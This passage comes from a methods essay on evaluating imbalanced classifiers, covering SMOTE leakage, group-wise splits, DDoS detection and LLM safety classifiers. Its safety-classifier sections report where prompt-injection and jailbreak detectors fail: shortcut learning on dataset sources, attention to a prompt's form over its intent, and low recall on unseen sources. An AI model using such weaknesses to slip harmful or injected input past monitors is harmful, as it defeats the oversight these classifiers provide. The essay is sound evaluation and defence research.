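| OpenOrca | 9,997 | 0% | 98.0% | |
| 10k Prompts | 9,924 | 0% | 92.4% | |
| SoftAge | 1,001 | 0% | 95.1% | |

The gaps between the last two columns run from 1.2 to 25.4 points, but they are approximate because the official test sets contain different prompts from the samples used for holdout. For an all-benign source, accuracy is one minus the false positive rate, so false alarms on the Enron emails rose from 0.8% to 17.4%. The results are also hard to predict. AdvBench and HarmBench both consist of harmful requests, yet the probe caught 91% of one and 43% of the other. The Llama probe caught nearly all of InjecAgent, while the probe on the smallest Qwen model caught none of it.

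Part of the loss comes from the decision threshold, which Fomin fixed at 0.5 for this table. The best threshold for a single source ranged from 0.01 to 0.73, so a probe can rank a source's prompts fairly well even when 0.5 is the wrong cut-off for that source. The pooled AUC also falls if all the scores for one source are shifted up or down, because it compares prompts from different sources, scored by different probes.

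### Recognising the source

Fomin's explanation starts with how labels are distributed across the sources. Six of the 17 sources are entirely malicious and five are entirely benign, and these eleven supply 61% of the prompts. In these eleven, any feature that identifies the source also identifies the label. A probe could learn to label text formatted like an Enron email as benign without learning anything about attacks.

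His class counts show how well a classifier could score by recognising only the source of each prompt. A rule that scored each prompt by the share of malicious prompts in its source would label about 90% of the prompts correctly and have an AUC of about 0.97, well above the 0.912 that the real probe achieved on new sources. Such a rule is like the imagined hate speech detector that recognised only two prolific authors.

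The sources are also easy to tell apart. Fomin trained a second classifier to identify the source of each prompt. It was right 89.1% of the time using the same activations and 96.6% of the time using another representation of them, compared with 5.6% for guessing. Some sources have an obvious identifying feature, such as the system message about guarding a password that comes with every Mosscap prompt. But ordinary conversations can often be traced to their source too. *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling* (2026) describes a classifier that identified which of three collections a chatbot conversation came from, using only the user's messages. It was right 72.5% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing, and 65.3% of the time when trained on just 400 conversations per collection.

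Prompts can carry traces of the model that wrote them, as Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026), in *BELLS-O*, found while building a benchmark of safety classifiers. In their first run, a small Mistral model detected about 97% of the harmful examples and ranked first by a wide margin, but a modified Mistral model had written some of those examples. After they paraphrased the 380 synthetic harmful prompts with a different model, the Mistral classifier's detection rate fell to 94%, and no other system's score changed materially. They attribute the drop to a "fingerprint" left by the generator, though they could not independently check that the paraphrasing had removed it.

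Single-class sources can't fully explain Fomin's gap. On five sources that contain both classes (he excluded BIPIA, which is 95% malicious), cross-validation still overestimated performance by 12.5 points on average. A prompt's source is a weak predictor of its label in these five, but a probe can learn what attacks look like in one source, and this may not help it on others.

Holding out a source may also remove a kind of attack from training, as can happen when a whole campaign is held out of DDoS data. Fomin tested this by holding out whole categories, such as all the jailbreak sources together. Overall accuracy fell by only another 2.6 points, although for plain harmful requests it fell from 71.1% to 44.6%. So most of the overall loss had already occurred when a single source was held out. Either the probe depends on details of each source, or sources in the same category contain quite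 different attacks, but the test doesn't show which.

### Duplicates between sources

Copied prompts are another possible cause, so Fomin searched for them across datasets. Exact duplicates made up 10.5% of the prompts, and all of them were benign prompts shared between datasets that contained only benign prompts.

These duplicates can't have created the gap and probably made it look smaller. If a prompt is in both Dolly and OpenOrca, holding out Dolly leaves a correctly labeled copy in the training data. Fomin writes that holding out whole datasets eliminates the leakage, but this is true only of copies within one dataset, and his audit gives no count of those. He rightly concludes that removing the duplicates would, if anything, widen the gap.

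Text from the same source was also more alike than text from different sources, with an average embedding similarity of 0.635 against 0.545. A random split therefore tests the probe on prompts that are closer to its training data than prompts from a new source would be, even when no prompts are copied.

### Seven remedies that did not close the gap

Fomin tried seven ways of making the probe depend less on the source. The first six used Llama-3.1-8B and the last used Gemma-3-27B.

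| Remedy | Change in overall performance on held-out sources (points) |
|---|---|
| Adversarial training against a classifier that guesses the source | +0.4 |
| Deleting the 16 directions in the activations that best identify the source | −1.75 |
| Weighting prompts by the inverse of their dataset's size | −1.0 |
| Weighting by the inverse square root of the size | −0.5 |
| Balancing the attack categories | −0.8 |
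| Balancing the classes | 0.0 within each dataset, −0.1 overall |
| Zeroing 22 features identified as shortcuts | +0.7 |

None came close to recovering the 8 points. Class balancing could add little because the probe already used class weighting, and 47% of the collection was malicious, so a shortage of malicious examples was not the problem. SMOTE would be no more likely to help, because it interpolates between prompts from sources already in the training data.

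To find the shortcuts, Fomin used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites the activations as a much longer list of features, few of them active at once. Each feature j has a weight w_j in the full classifier and a weight w_j^(−i) when dataset i is left out. He measured how much of the weight survives in the worst case:

r_j = the smallest value, over all datasets i, of w_j^(−i) ÷ w_j

A feature whose weight falls from 2.0 to 0.3 when one dataset is missing has an r of 0.15. With a cut-off of 0.5, 14 of Llama's 50 most heavily weighted features (28%) and 22 of Gemma's (44%) counted as shortcuts. Llama's share ranged from 14% with a cut-off of 0.3 to 56% with a cut-off of 0.7.

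Removing the 14 shortcuts barely changed the average AUC for Llama, which went from 0.867 to 0.866. Fomin attributes this to other features taking over, so he doesn't claim that the shortcuts cause the gap. But according to his appendix, the figure is an average of AUCs calculated within each mixed source, and these don't change if all the scores for a source move up or down together. If the shortcuts mainly made whole sources look more or less suspicious, this average would not show that effect.

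Fomin gives more weight to the experiment that deleted 16 directions. Deleting the 16 directions that identify the source lowered performance by an average of 1.75 points, compared with a change of 0.02 for 16 random directions, so the source directions must also carry information about attacks. The effect ranged from a gain of 21 points on LLMail to a loss of 34 on InjecAgent. He considers the result consistent with an overlap between the source and attack signals, but not proof that the source signal causes the attack signal's failure to transfer.

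### Why this is a different error

Fomin's cross-validation contains no synthetic rows, and no training prompt is built from a test prompt. Apart from the effect of any duplicates, its score of 0.996 is a fair estimate of how the probe would do on new prompts from the same sources in the same proportions, but nobody will use the probe on such prompts. Oversampling before the split, by contrast, gives a score that isn't a fair estimate for any real data, because the training rows contain information about the test rows.

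Moving SMOTE after the split therefore corrects only one of the two errors. Reordering the steps would not have lowered Fomin's 0.996, and only testing on data from a source missing from training could show that it was too optimistic. The problem with his result is closer to that of flows from a single DDoS run, or hateful tweets by a handful of authors, than to the SMOTE error.

Holdout scores don't exactly predict performance in real use either. Fomin notes that they will be too high if the datasets were all made in similar ways, and may be wrong in either direction if the datasets don't resemble real traffic. The size of the test also matters. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) uses a similar design, with four jailbreak sources for training and five others for testing, but its test set has only 100 benign prompts, all from one source, so it provides little evidence about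 false alarms on other benign prompts.

Similarly, Young (2025) found in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* that all ten guard models tested scored lower on newly written prompts than on public ones.

### Half harmful in the test, rarely harmful in use

Results on data from a new source can still mislead if the mix of harmful and benign items is unrealistic. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) combines seven public benchmarks, each cut to about 100 harmful and 100 benign items. Waibl and colleagues' set of requests has 1,100 harmful prompts and 300 benign ones, so 79% are harmful. The HarmBench prompts that Choi and colleagues used to test ExpGuard are all harmful, so a rule that flags everything would have an F1 of 100%, higher than ExpGuard's 99.2%.

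About half the prompts in Choi and colleagues' own test set also appear to be harmful. They report that ExpGuard has a false positive rate of 2.4%, a miss rate of 10.5% and an F1 of 93.3% on the prompts. These figures are consistent with each other only if the harmful share is close to 50%. The table shows what precision would be at other shares, with the same recall (89.5%) and false positive rate. The lower shares are assumptions, not measurements of any service's traffic.

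| Share of prompts that are harmful | Precision | F1 | False alarms per harmful prompt caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 97% | 93% | 0.03 |
| 10% | 81% | 85% | 0.2 |
| 1% | 27% | 42% | 2.7 |
| 0.1% | 4% | 7% | 27 |

If 1% of prompts are harmful, a service that receives 100,000 prompts would have 1,000 harmful ones, of which the classifier would catch 895. It would also wrongly flag 2,376 of the 99,000 harmless ones. Whether this is acceptable depends on what the service does with flagged prompts. A wrong flag does little harm if the prompt only goes to a second, slower classifier, but if the service refuses to answer, each wrong flag leaves a user without a response to a harmless prompt.

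The 2.4% false positive rate might not hold in ordinary use. It could be lower, because the benign prompts in this test deal with sensitive terms and everyday requests could be easier to classify. But ExpGuard's false positive rate was 7.1% on ToxicChat, a set of prompts that real users sent to a chatbot, and averaged 14.8% over five public tests. If 1% of prompts were harmful, ExpGuard's false positive rate and recall (88.1%) on ToxicChat would give a precision of about 11%. Labelling rules differ between tests, so some of the false positives may reflect disagreements about what counts as harmful.

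A threshold chosen on one set of benign prompts may also fail on another. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) studied detectors that, like Fomin's probe, use the language model's internal activity. They set thresholds to flag 5% of the curated instructions in Dolly. At those thresholds, one detector flagged 11.6% to 27.2% of benign prompts in ToxicChat, depending on the language model. Dolly was also the easiest of Fomin's benign sources, with false alarms on 0.4% of its prompts, compared with 7.6% for 10k Prompts and 17.4% for the Enron emails.

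### Too few benign prompts to measure a low rate

Several systems have near-perfect scores in BELLS-O. Qwen3Guard in its strict mode detected the most harmful requests, 94.9%, with a false positive rate of 0.0%. But that rate is based on only 300 benign prompts, so the true rate could be as high as 1%, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval. If 1% of prompts were harmful, precision could then be anywhere between 49% and 100%. Waibl and colleagues repeated the evaluation five times, which shows how stable the verdicts are but adds no new benign prompts. They also excluded borderline content, so the test provides little evidence about the requests most likely to cause false alarms.

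Their jailbreak tests include harmless requests written in the unusual forms that attackers use. On these, the median false positive rate was 50.4% for specialised detectors and 14.2% for general-purpose language models asked to judge the prompts. Lakera Guard, which had the highest detection rate, caught 95.3% of the attacks but also flagged 81.9% of the harmless prompts. Waibl and colleagues conclude that the specialised detectors respond more to a prompt's form than to its intent. A detector could learn to do this from training data in which unusual forms nearly always come with harmful requests, much as Fomin's probe could learn to recognise a source.

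### Recall at a fixed false positive rate

One way to compare classifiers is to set their thresholds so that they all flag the same share of benign prompts, then measure how many harmful prompts each one catches. Choi and colleagues did this for about a dozen systems. The table shows the prompt results for three of them, the third being Meta's Llama Guard 3. The public figures are averages over five tests.

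| Classifier | Recall at 1% false positives, ExpGuard's test | Recall at 1%, public tests | Recall at 5%, public tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExpGuard | 86.2% | 58.1% | 78.4% |
| WildGuard | 67.0% | 44.6% | 66.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 35.5% | 48.2% | 67.6% |

ExpGuard scored 28 points lower on the public tests than on its own developers' test, while Llama Guard 3 scored 13 points higher. Much of this difference doesn't show in the F1 scores. On Aegis 2.0, one of the public tests, WildGuard had a respectable F1 of 80.8%, but it did so by flagging 41.2% of the benign prompts. With the threshold set to flag 1% of benign prompts, it caught only 4.6% of the harmful ones.

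The choice of false positive rate can change which system looks better. At its default threshold, Fomin's Llama probe caught 66.7% of indirect prompt injections from held-out sources, while Meta's Prompt Guard 2 caught 37.3%. But the probe also flagged 6.8% of benign prompts, compared with 0.4% for Prompt Guard 2. When Fomin tightened the probe's threshold to match that 0.4%, the probe caught 20.5% of the injections. His introduction says that the probes lead at matched false positive rates on this kind of attack, which holds for his comparison with Llama Guard but not with Prompt Guard 2.

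### Calibration and the cost of errors

Some services use a classifier's confidence directly, for example to decide which prompts a person should review. This works best if the classifier is well calibrated, meaning it is right about 90% of the time when its confidence is 90%. Expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. Choi and colleagues report an error of 5.4% for ExpGuard on their own prompts and an average of 7.6% on public ones. Hu found errors of 12.6% to 36.8% for six general-purpose models, all overconfident. Rescaling each model's confidence with a single fitted number cut the error by a factor of 2.8 to 6, without changing any decision.

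A classifier calibrated on a balanced test set won't stay calibrated on traffic with a different share of harmful prompts. Suppose a prompt has a 90% chance of being harmful, or odds of 9 to 1, when half of all prompts are harmful. If only 1% of prompts are harmful and nothing else changes, the odds fall to 9 to 99, a chance of about 8%.

Hu's results also show how much the choice of model depends on the mix of harmful and benign items. Qwen2.5-32B flagged 18.6% of benign items and missed 8.7% of harmful ones. OLMo-2-7B flagged fewer benign items (9.8%) but missed more harmful ones (54.1%). The table converts these rates into total errors per 1,000 items and adds a rule that never flags anything.

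| Errors per 1,000 items | Half harmful | 1% harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 137 | 185 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 320 | 102 |
| Flag nothing | 500 | 10 |

Hu likewise finds that OLMo does best of the tested models when harmful content is rare and both kinds of error count equally. But when only 1% of items are harmful, flagging nothing would produce even fewer errors, so counting all errors equally makes little sense there. By these figures, either model would be worth using only if missing a harmful item were at least 20 times as bad as a false alarm. That is surely true of instructions for making a weapon, but it may not be true of a rude joke. Many of Hu's benign items were chosen to provoke false alarms, so the required ratio could be lower on everyday requests.

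## How to split, resample and report correctly

DDoS flows and prompts for a safety classifier need the same evaluation procedure. Its steps must be ordered so that none of them learns from the test rows or uses them to create new rows.

### The steps in order

```
remove exact duplicates
give every row a group: attack run, user, seed prompt or source
split by group into development rows and test rows

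for each candidate (model, settings, remedy for imbalance):
    for each split of the development groups into train and validation:
        fit scaling and feature selection on train
        resample train only
        fit the model on train
        save its scores for validation, at the natural class mix

choose the candidate and the threshold from the saved scores
refit the chosen steps on all development rows
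score the test rows once, at the natural class mix
```

Removing duplicates before the split prevents a row and its copy from ending up on opposite sides, but it changes the class mix if one class has more duplicates than the others. Grouping all copies of a row so they stay on the same side also prevents this leak and keeps the class mix as recorded.

Rows can share an origin in more than one way. If prompts A and B are rewrites of one seed, and B and C quote the same web page, all three belong in one group. Benign flows have no attack run, so their group has to be the capture file or a block of time. Some datasets have too few groups to split this way. CIC-IDS2017 has only one DDoS run, so all its DDoS flows end up on one side of the split, and a researcher who wants to train and test on DDoS needs a second dataset.

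Scaling comes before SMOTE because SMOTE searches for nearest neighbours. In unscaled flow data, byte counts in the millions would dominate the distances between rows, and a column that runs from 0 to 1 would hardly affect them.

For a false positive rate of 1%, the researcher sets the threshold at the score that 1% of benign validation rows exceed. The final refit changes the model slightly, so the rate on the test set will differ a little from the target, and the test-set rate is the one to publish.

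Using the test set only once is the step researchers most often skip. In 35 of the 71 experimental studies of resampling that Intharah and colleagues examined, researchers used results on the evaluation data to choose their own method's settings or the amount of resampling. One study compared the best of 294 configurations of its own method with the best of two for plain SMOTE. If all configurations were equally good and their scores varied independently by chance, with a standard deviation of one point, the best of 294 would look about 2.9 points better than it is, and the best of two about 0.6. Real configurations resemble one another, so the actual bias is smaller, but it still favours the method with more configurations.

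### What a pipeline object enforces

A pipeline object bundles the preparation steps and the model so that software can treat them as one model. In Python, the inner loop above shrinks to this:

```python
pipe = Pipeline([
    ("scale", MinMaxScaler()),
    ("select", SelectKBest(k=30)),
    ("smote", SMOTE()),
    ("model", RandomForestClassifier()),
])
cross_validate(pipe, X_dev, y_dev, groups=run_id,
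               cv=StratifiedGroupKFold(5), scoring="roc_auc")
```

For each fold, `cross_validate` fits the whole pipeline on the training part. The scaler takes its minimum and maximum from those rows, the selector picks 30 columns, SMOTE adds synthetic rows, and the forest trains on the result. When the pipeline scores the validation part, it applies the scaling and the column choice but skips SMOTE, because imbalanced-learn's `Pipeline` runs samplers only during fitting (source code by Duchesnay, Varoquaux and colleagues).

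The `Pipeline` here has to be the one from imbalanced-learn. SMOTE adds rows, and scikit-learn's own `Pipeline` accepts only steps that transform columns, according to the documentation of abess, a package for selecting variables. In R, tidymodels offers the same protection.

Duchesnay and colleagues warn that a pipeline's `fit_transform` returns a resampled dataset, while calling `fit` and then `transform` does not. Someone who uses the recommended pipeline only to prepare data, calls `fit_transform` on the full table and then splits the output has still resampled before the split.

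### What a pipeline cannot catch

A pipeline prevents leakage only from the steps inside it. It doesn't help if the file already contains synthetic rows, or if a language model rewrote the prompts before the split. It also doesn't identify related rows, so without the `groups` argument and a splitter that uses it, the code above would put flows from one attack run in both the training and test data without raising an error.

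Splitting before oversampling does not prevent inflated scores if a column reveals the label. Chakravorty and Elsayed (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Machine Learning for Cloud Cryptojacking Detection*, used DS2OS, a dataset of traffic between connected devices, as a stand-in for traffic from hijacked cloud machines. They applied SMOTE only to the training rows and left the class proportions of the test set unchanged. With all twelve columns, XGBoost still reached an F1 of 0.999 for attacks, because the attacks came in blocks of time and the timestamp revealed the label. Removing the timestamp lowered the F1 to 0.90, and a model with only five behavioural columns scored 0.59.

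They screened for such columns with a lookup rule that uses one column at a time and guesses the most common label for each of its values. If the rule is right for a share L of the rows, and the majority class makes up a share p_maj, the adjusted score is:

L* = (L − p_maj) ÷ (1 − p_maj)

The adjustment matters because 97.2% of these rows are normal, so even a useless column gets an L of 0.972. The timestamp's L was 0.9999, which gives an L* of almost 1. But the formula scores the lookup rule on the same rows it was built from, so a column with a different value in every row gets a perfect L* even if the values are random. Removing the column and retraining, as Chakravorty and Elsayed also did, gives better evidence.

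### The case for oversampling

For researchers who split the data before oversampling, the largest benchmark supports its use, with conditions. As Intharah and colleagues recount, Kovács (2019) tested 85 oversampling methods on 104 imbalanced datasets with four kinds of model. Compared with no oversampling, SMOTE raised the average for every model and every score. Average AUC, for example, rose from 0.857 to 0.900 for a support vector machine and from 0.812 to 0.881 for a decision tree. The best of the more elaborate methods beat SMOTE's average AUC by only 0.003 to 0.009.

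The benchmark left out random forests and boosted trees, which are the usual choices for flow data. It also didn't compare oversampling with class weights or a tuned threshold.

*Benchmark of Data Preprocessing Methods for Imbalanced Classification* (2023) is closer to DDoS detection. It compares 16 methods on 23 datasets, six of them from cybersecurity, including thinned-out versions of CIC-IDS2017 and UNSW-NB15. Automated software searched for the best classifier each time, so the baseline was stronger than usual. The table shows average ranks on the six security datasets, from 1 (best) to 17 (worst). PR AUC is the area under the precision-recall curve. The last column covers only the part of the ROC curve where false positive rates are low enough to be useful.

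| Method | PR AUC | ROC AUC | ROC AUC at low false positive rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| No resampling | 5.2 | 6.5 | 11.0 |
| SMOTE | 5.5 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Copying minority rows | 8.7 | 8.7 | 7.3 |
| Random undersampling | 11.7 | 11.2 | 6.2 |

SMOTE made little difference to the first two scores but greatly improved the score at low false positive rates, which matter most in a network with few attacks. Moving the threshold can't produce that gain, because this score already covers every threshold in the range. I consider this the best evidence for using SMOTE in intrusion detection.

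However, ranks don't show the size of the gain. SMOTE also had four configurations and the baseline had only one, which helps SMOTE if the ranks use each method's best run. On one of the six datasets, a large collection of malware features, SMOTE ranked only twelfth at low false positive rates.

### The case against

Intharah and colleagues ran their own benchmark with six kinds of model on 106 datasets, for 636 combinations. SMOTE beat no resampling in 83.5% of combinations by G-mean, the square root of the product of the two classes' recalls. It did so in only 49.7% by ROC AUC and 34.3% by PR AUC, which don't depend on a threshold.

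The next table gives their median results for random forests, as differences from SMOTE. Positive numbers mean that the alternative did better.

| Alternative to SMOTE | G-mean | ROC AUC | PR AUC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No resampling | −0.046 | 0.000 | +0.006 | +0.003 |
| Class weights | +0.002 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| No resampling, tuned threshold | +0.039 | 0.000 | +0.006 | +0.003 |

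Boosted trees gave nearly the same results. The G-mean in the last row makes the tuned threshold look better than it is, because Intharah and colleagues chose the threshold to maximise the G-mean and left SMOTE at the default threshold of 0.5. The two AUC columns don't have this problem, and SMOTE shows no advantage in them.

Balancing mostly moves the threshold. If attacks make up a share p of the original data, balancing multiplies the odds that a flow is an attack by (1 − p) ÷ p, so the balanced model's output passes 0.5 exactly when the flow's original probability of being an attack passes p. With 1,000 attacks and 10,000 benign flows, a threshold of 0.5 after balancing is equivalent to a threshold of about 9% on the original data. The equivalence is exact for copying and class weights if the model estimates probabilities well, and approximate for SMOTE, which also changes where the minority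 rows lie.

The benchmarks' results differ partly because they used different models. Intharah and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Elor and Averbuch-Elor, which found that balancing helped weak models but not strong ones. Kovács also compared averages, which a few large gains can raise, while the percentages above are win rates. Neither benchmark is conclusive for DDoS data, since most of the datasets are small tables with few columns.

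### Damage to predicted probabilities

So balancing also makes the model's probabilities for the rare class too high. In the example above, when the model outputs 50%, the true chance is only 9%.

In their PubMed search, Intharah and colleagues also found 14 studies that compared calibration with and without oversampling. Nine reported worse calibration with it, four reported no harm and one had mixed results. Dividing the odds by (1 − p) ÷ p undoes the shift in principle, but Intharah and colleagues cite simulations in which recalibration didn't always fix the problem.

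Class weights don't avoid this problem. In the table above, they give the same Brier score as SMOTE, as expected from the calculation. Tuning the threshold avoids it because the predicted probabilities don't change.

### Rare attacks in NSL-KDD

*Systematically Optimized CNN-Transformer with Focal Loss for Imbalanced Intrusion Detection on NSL-KDD* (Sutradhar and Venkatesh, 2026) tested oversampling on an older intrusion dataset. The dataset's two rarest classes are remote-to-local attacks, in which an outsider gains access to a machine, and user-to-root attacks, in which an ordinary user gains full control.

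Their neural network used focal loss, which reduces the weight of examples the model already gets right. If the model gives the correct class probability q, the loss is −(1 − q)^γ log q. They set γ to 1.5, which multiplies −log q by 0.03 for an easy example with q = 0.9 and by 0.59 for a hard one with q = 0.3. They trained this network with and without applying SMOTE to the training rows. The counts in the table follow from their precision and recall.

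| Class and training data | Attacks found | Other rows given this label | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote-to-local, no oversampling | 603 of 750 | 72 | 84.6% |
| Remote-to-local, SMOTE | 713 of 750 | 316 | 80.2% |
| User-to-root, no oversampling | 31 of 50 | 8 | 69.7% |
| User-to-root, SMOTE | 42 of 50 | 123 | 39.1% |

F1 was higher without oversampling for both classes, but the network with SMOTE found more attacks. For user-to-root attacks, it found 11 more but also produced 115 more wrong labels. An operator who fears a missed takeover might accept that trade. A lower threshold on the network without SMOTE might have offered a similar trade, but Sutradhar and Venkatesh didn't test one.

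The size of the F1 gap is uncertain. The test set has only 50 user-to-root attacks, and Sutradhar and Venkatesh chose γ by comparing results on that same test set. Their tables also conflict. An earlier experiment, described as using SMOTE with the same γ, gave an F1 of 56.2% for these attacks instead of 39.1%. But its results at γ = 0 are identical to those of a baseline described as having no oversampling, so it may not have used SMOTE. Either way, F1 is at least 13 points higher without oversampling, and two runs with supposedly identical settings differ by at least as much.

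The evidence favours starting with a strong model, no resampling and a tuned threshold. SMOTE and class weights can then be tested in the loop as further candidates, judged by recall at the false positive rate the operator can tolerate. There is even less reason to make oversampling the default for text, where correct use has raised scores by less than a point.

### Checking one's own pipeline

Researchers can train the same model twice, once with resampling before the split and once with resampling after it, and compare the AUCs, since the changed class mix doesn't affect AUC. A large gap shows how much resampling before the split would have inflated the result. A small gap may mean that the classes are easy to separate, that the model can't exploit synthetic neighbours, or that both runs share another leak, such as flows from the same attack run appearing in both the training and test sets.

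imbalanced-learn's manual adds a useful control, a set of real rows that neither order touches. Its example uses census data with the rare class cut to 300 rows and reports balanced accuracy.

| Procedure | Cross-validation | Rows set aside |
|---|---|---|
| No resampling | 0.609 | 0.628 |
| Resampling before cross-validation | 0.724 | 0.698 |
| Resampling in a pipeline | 0.732 | 0.727 |

The manual gives leakage as the reason for the drop from 0.724 to 0.698. That is doubtful, because the example uses random undersampling, which creates no copies or blends, and the cross-validation scores varied by 0.042 between folds. The check is well designed, but one run on so few rare cases can't distinguish a small leak from chance.

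Developers can check for leakage by tracing each synthetic row to its parents, which requires a version of SMOTE that saves the row numbers of the seed and partner. No synthetic training row should have a parent in the validation or test set. For generated prompts, the equivalent record lists the seed and any examples that the developer put in the instructions to the language model. The check is exact for recorded relationships but misses all others. For example, it would miss two seeds copied from the same forum post, or two flows from one attack run if neither is a parent of the other's synthetic rows.

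To check for leaks, the researcher measures the distance from each test row to the nearest training row, using scaled columns for flows or embeddings for text. A distance of zero means a duplicate. Other distances are best compared with the typical distance between rows from different groups, since new data should lie about that far from the training set. Test rows that lie much closer are worth inspecting. But two separate floods can produce nearly identical flows without any leak, and an encoded or heavily disguised copy of a prompt can seem far from the original. Distance also doesn't show whether the closeness raised the score.

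**Shuffle the labels.** The researcher assigns the labels to rows at random before any other step, then runs everything as usual. Nothing remains to learn, so the AUC should be near 0.5. With m attacks and n benign flows in the test set, its standard error is about:

√((m + n + 1) ÷ (12mn))

With shuffled labels, the AUC for 200 attacks and 2,000 benign flows has a standard error of 0.021, so an AUC above about 0.54 points to a leak. This test clearly detects SMOTE before the split if the model is a deep tree or a nearest-neighbour classifier, but it might miss the error with logistic regression. It also detects features learned from test labels, as in one of the hate speech detectors, provided the labels are shuffled before those features are learned.

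Shuffling labels row by row misses leaks between related rows. Flows from one attack run normally share a label, but the shuffle gives them different ones, so recognising the run no longer helps the model. Giving all flows from a run the same random label makes recognising the run useful again, which exposes a split that ignores groups. This test needs many groups, because with only ten runs the score will often be far from 0.5 by chance. Neither shuffle would reliably detect the timestamp leak in DS2OS, because random labels no longer match the times of the real attacks.

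### What to report

The following details would let a reader judge a score without the code.

| Item | DDoS detector | Safety classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Where resampling happened | Method, step and number of rows added | The same, plus the source of the seeds for generated examples |
| How groups were formed | Attack run, capture file or block of time | User, seed prompt, source text or dataset |
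| Counts per class in each part | Real and synthetic flows in training, validation and test | Real and generated examples in training, validation and test |
| False positive rate at the chosen threshold | With the number of benign flows tested | With the number of benign prompts, everyday and borderline ones separately |
| Result on an unseen source | Another network, with the attack types missing from training | A dataset that supplied no training examples or seeds |

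Readers can use class counts to work out a baseline that the paper may not mention. Chakravorty and Elsayed list 104,381 normal rows and 3,005 attacks in their DS2OS test set, so a rule that labels everything normal would be 97.2% accurate. Their tree models are less accurate, at about 96.3%. The models are still more useful than the rule because they detect 96.6% of the attacks, but 57% of their alarms are false, even though their false positive rate is only 3.8%.

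To show with 95% confidence that a false positive rate is below 0.1%, a test needs about 3,000 independent benign cases, even if the detector raises no false alarms. Thousands of flows from one afternoon are not independent, so a report should give the number of groups as well as the number of rows.

Researchers leave out the result on an unseen source more often than any other item. Of the 110 applications that Intharah and colleagues read in full, six tested the model on data from another source. Even within one dataset, a harder test can lower the score. Chakravorty and Elsayed's models scored above 99.5% on a random split of NSL-KDD but between 77% and 80% on its official test set, which includes attack types missing from the training data.
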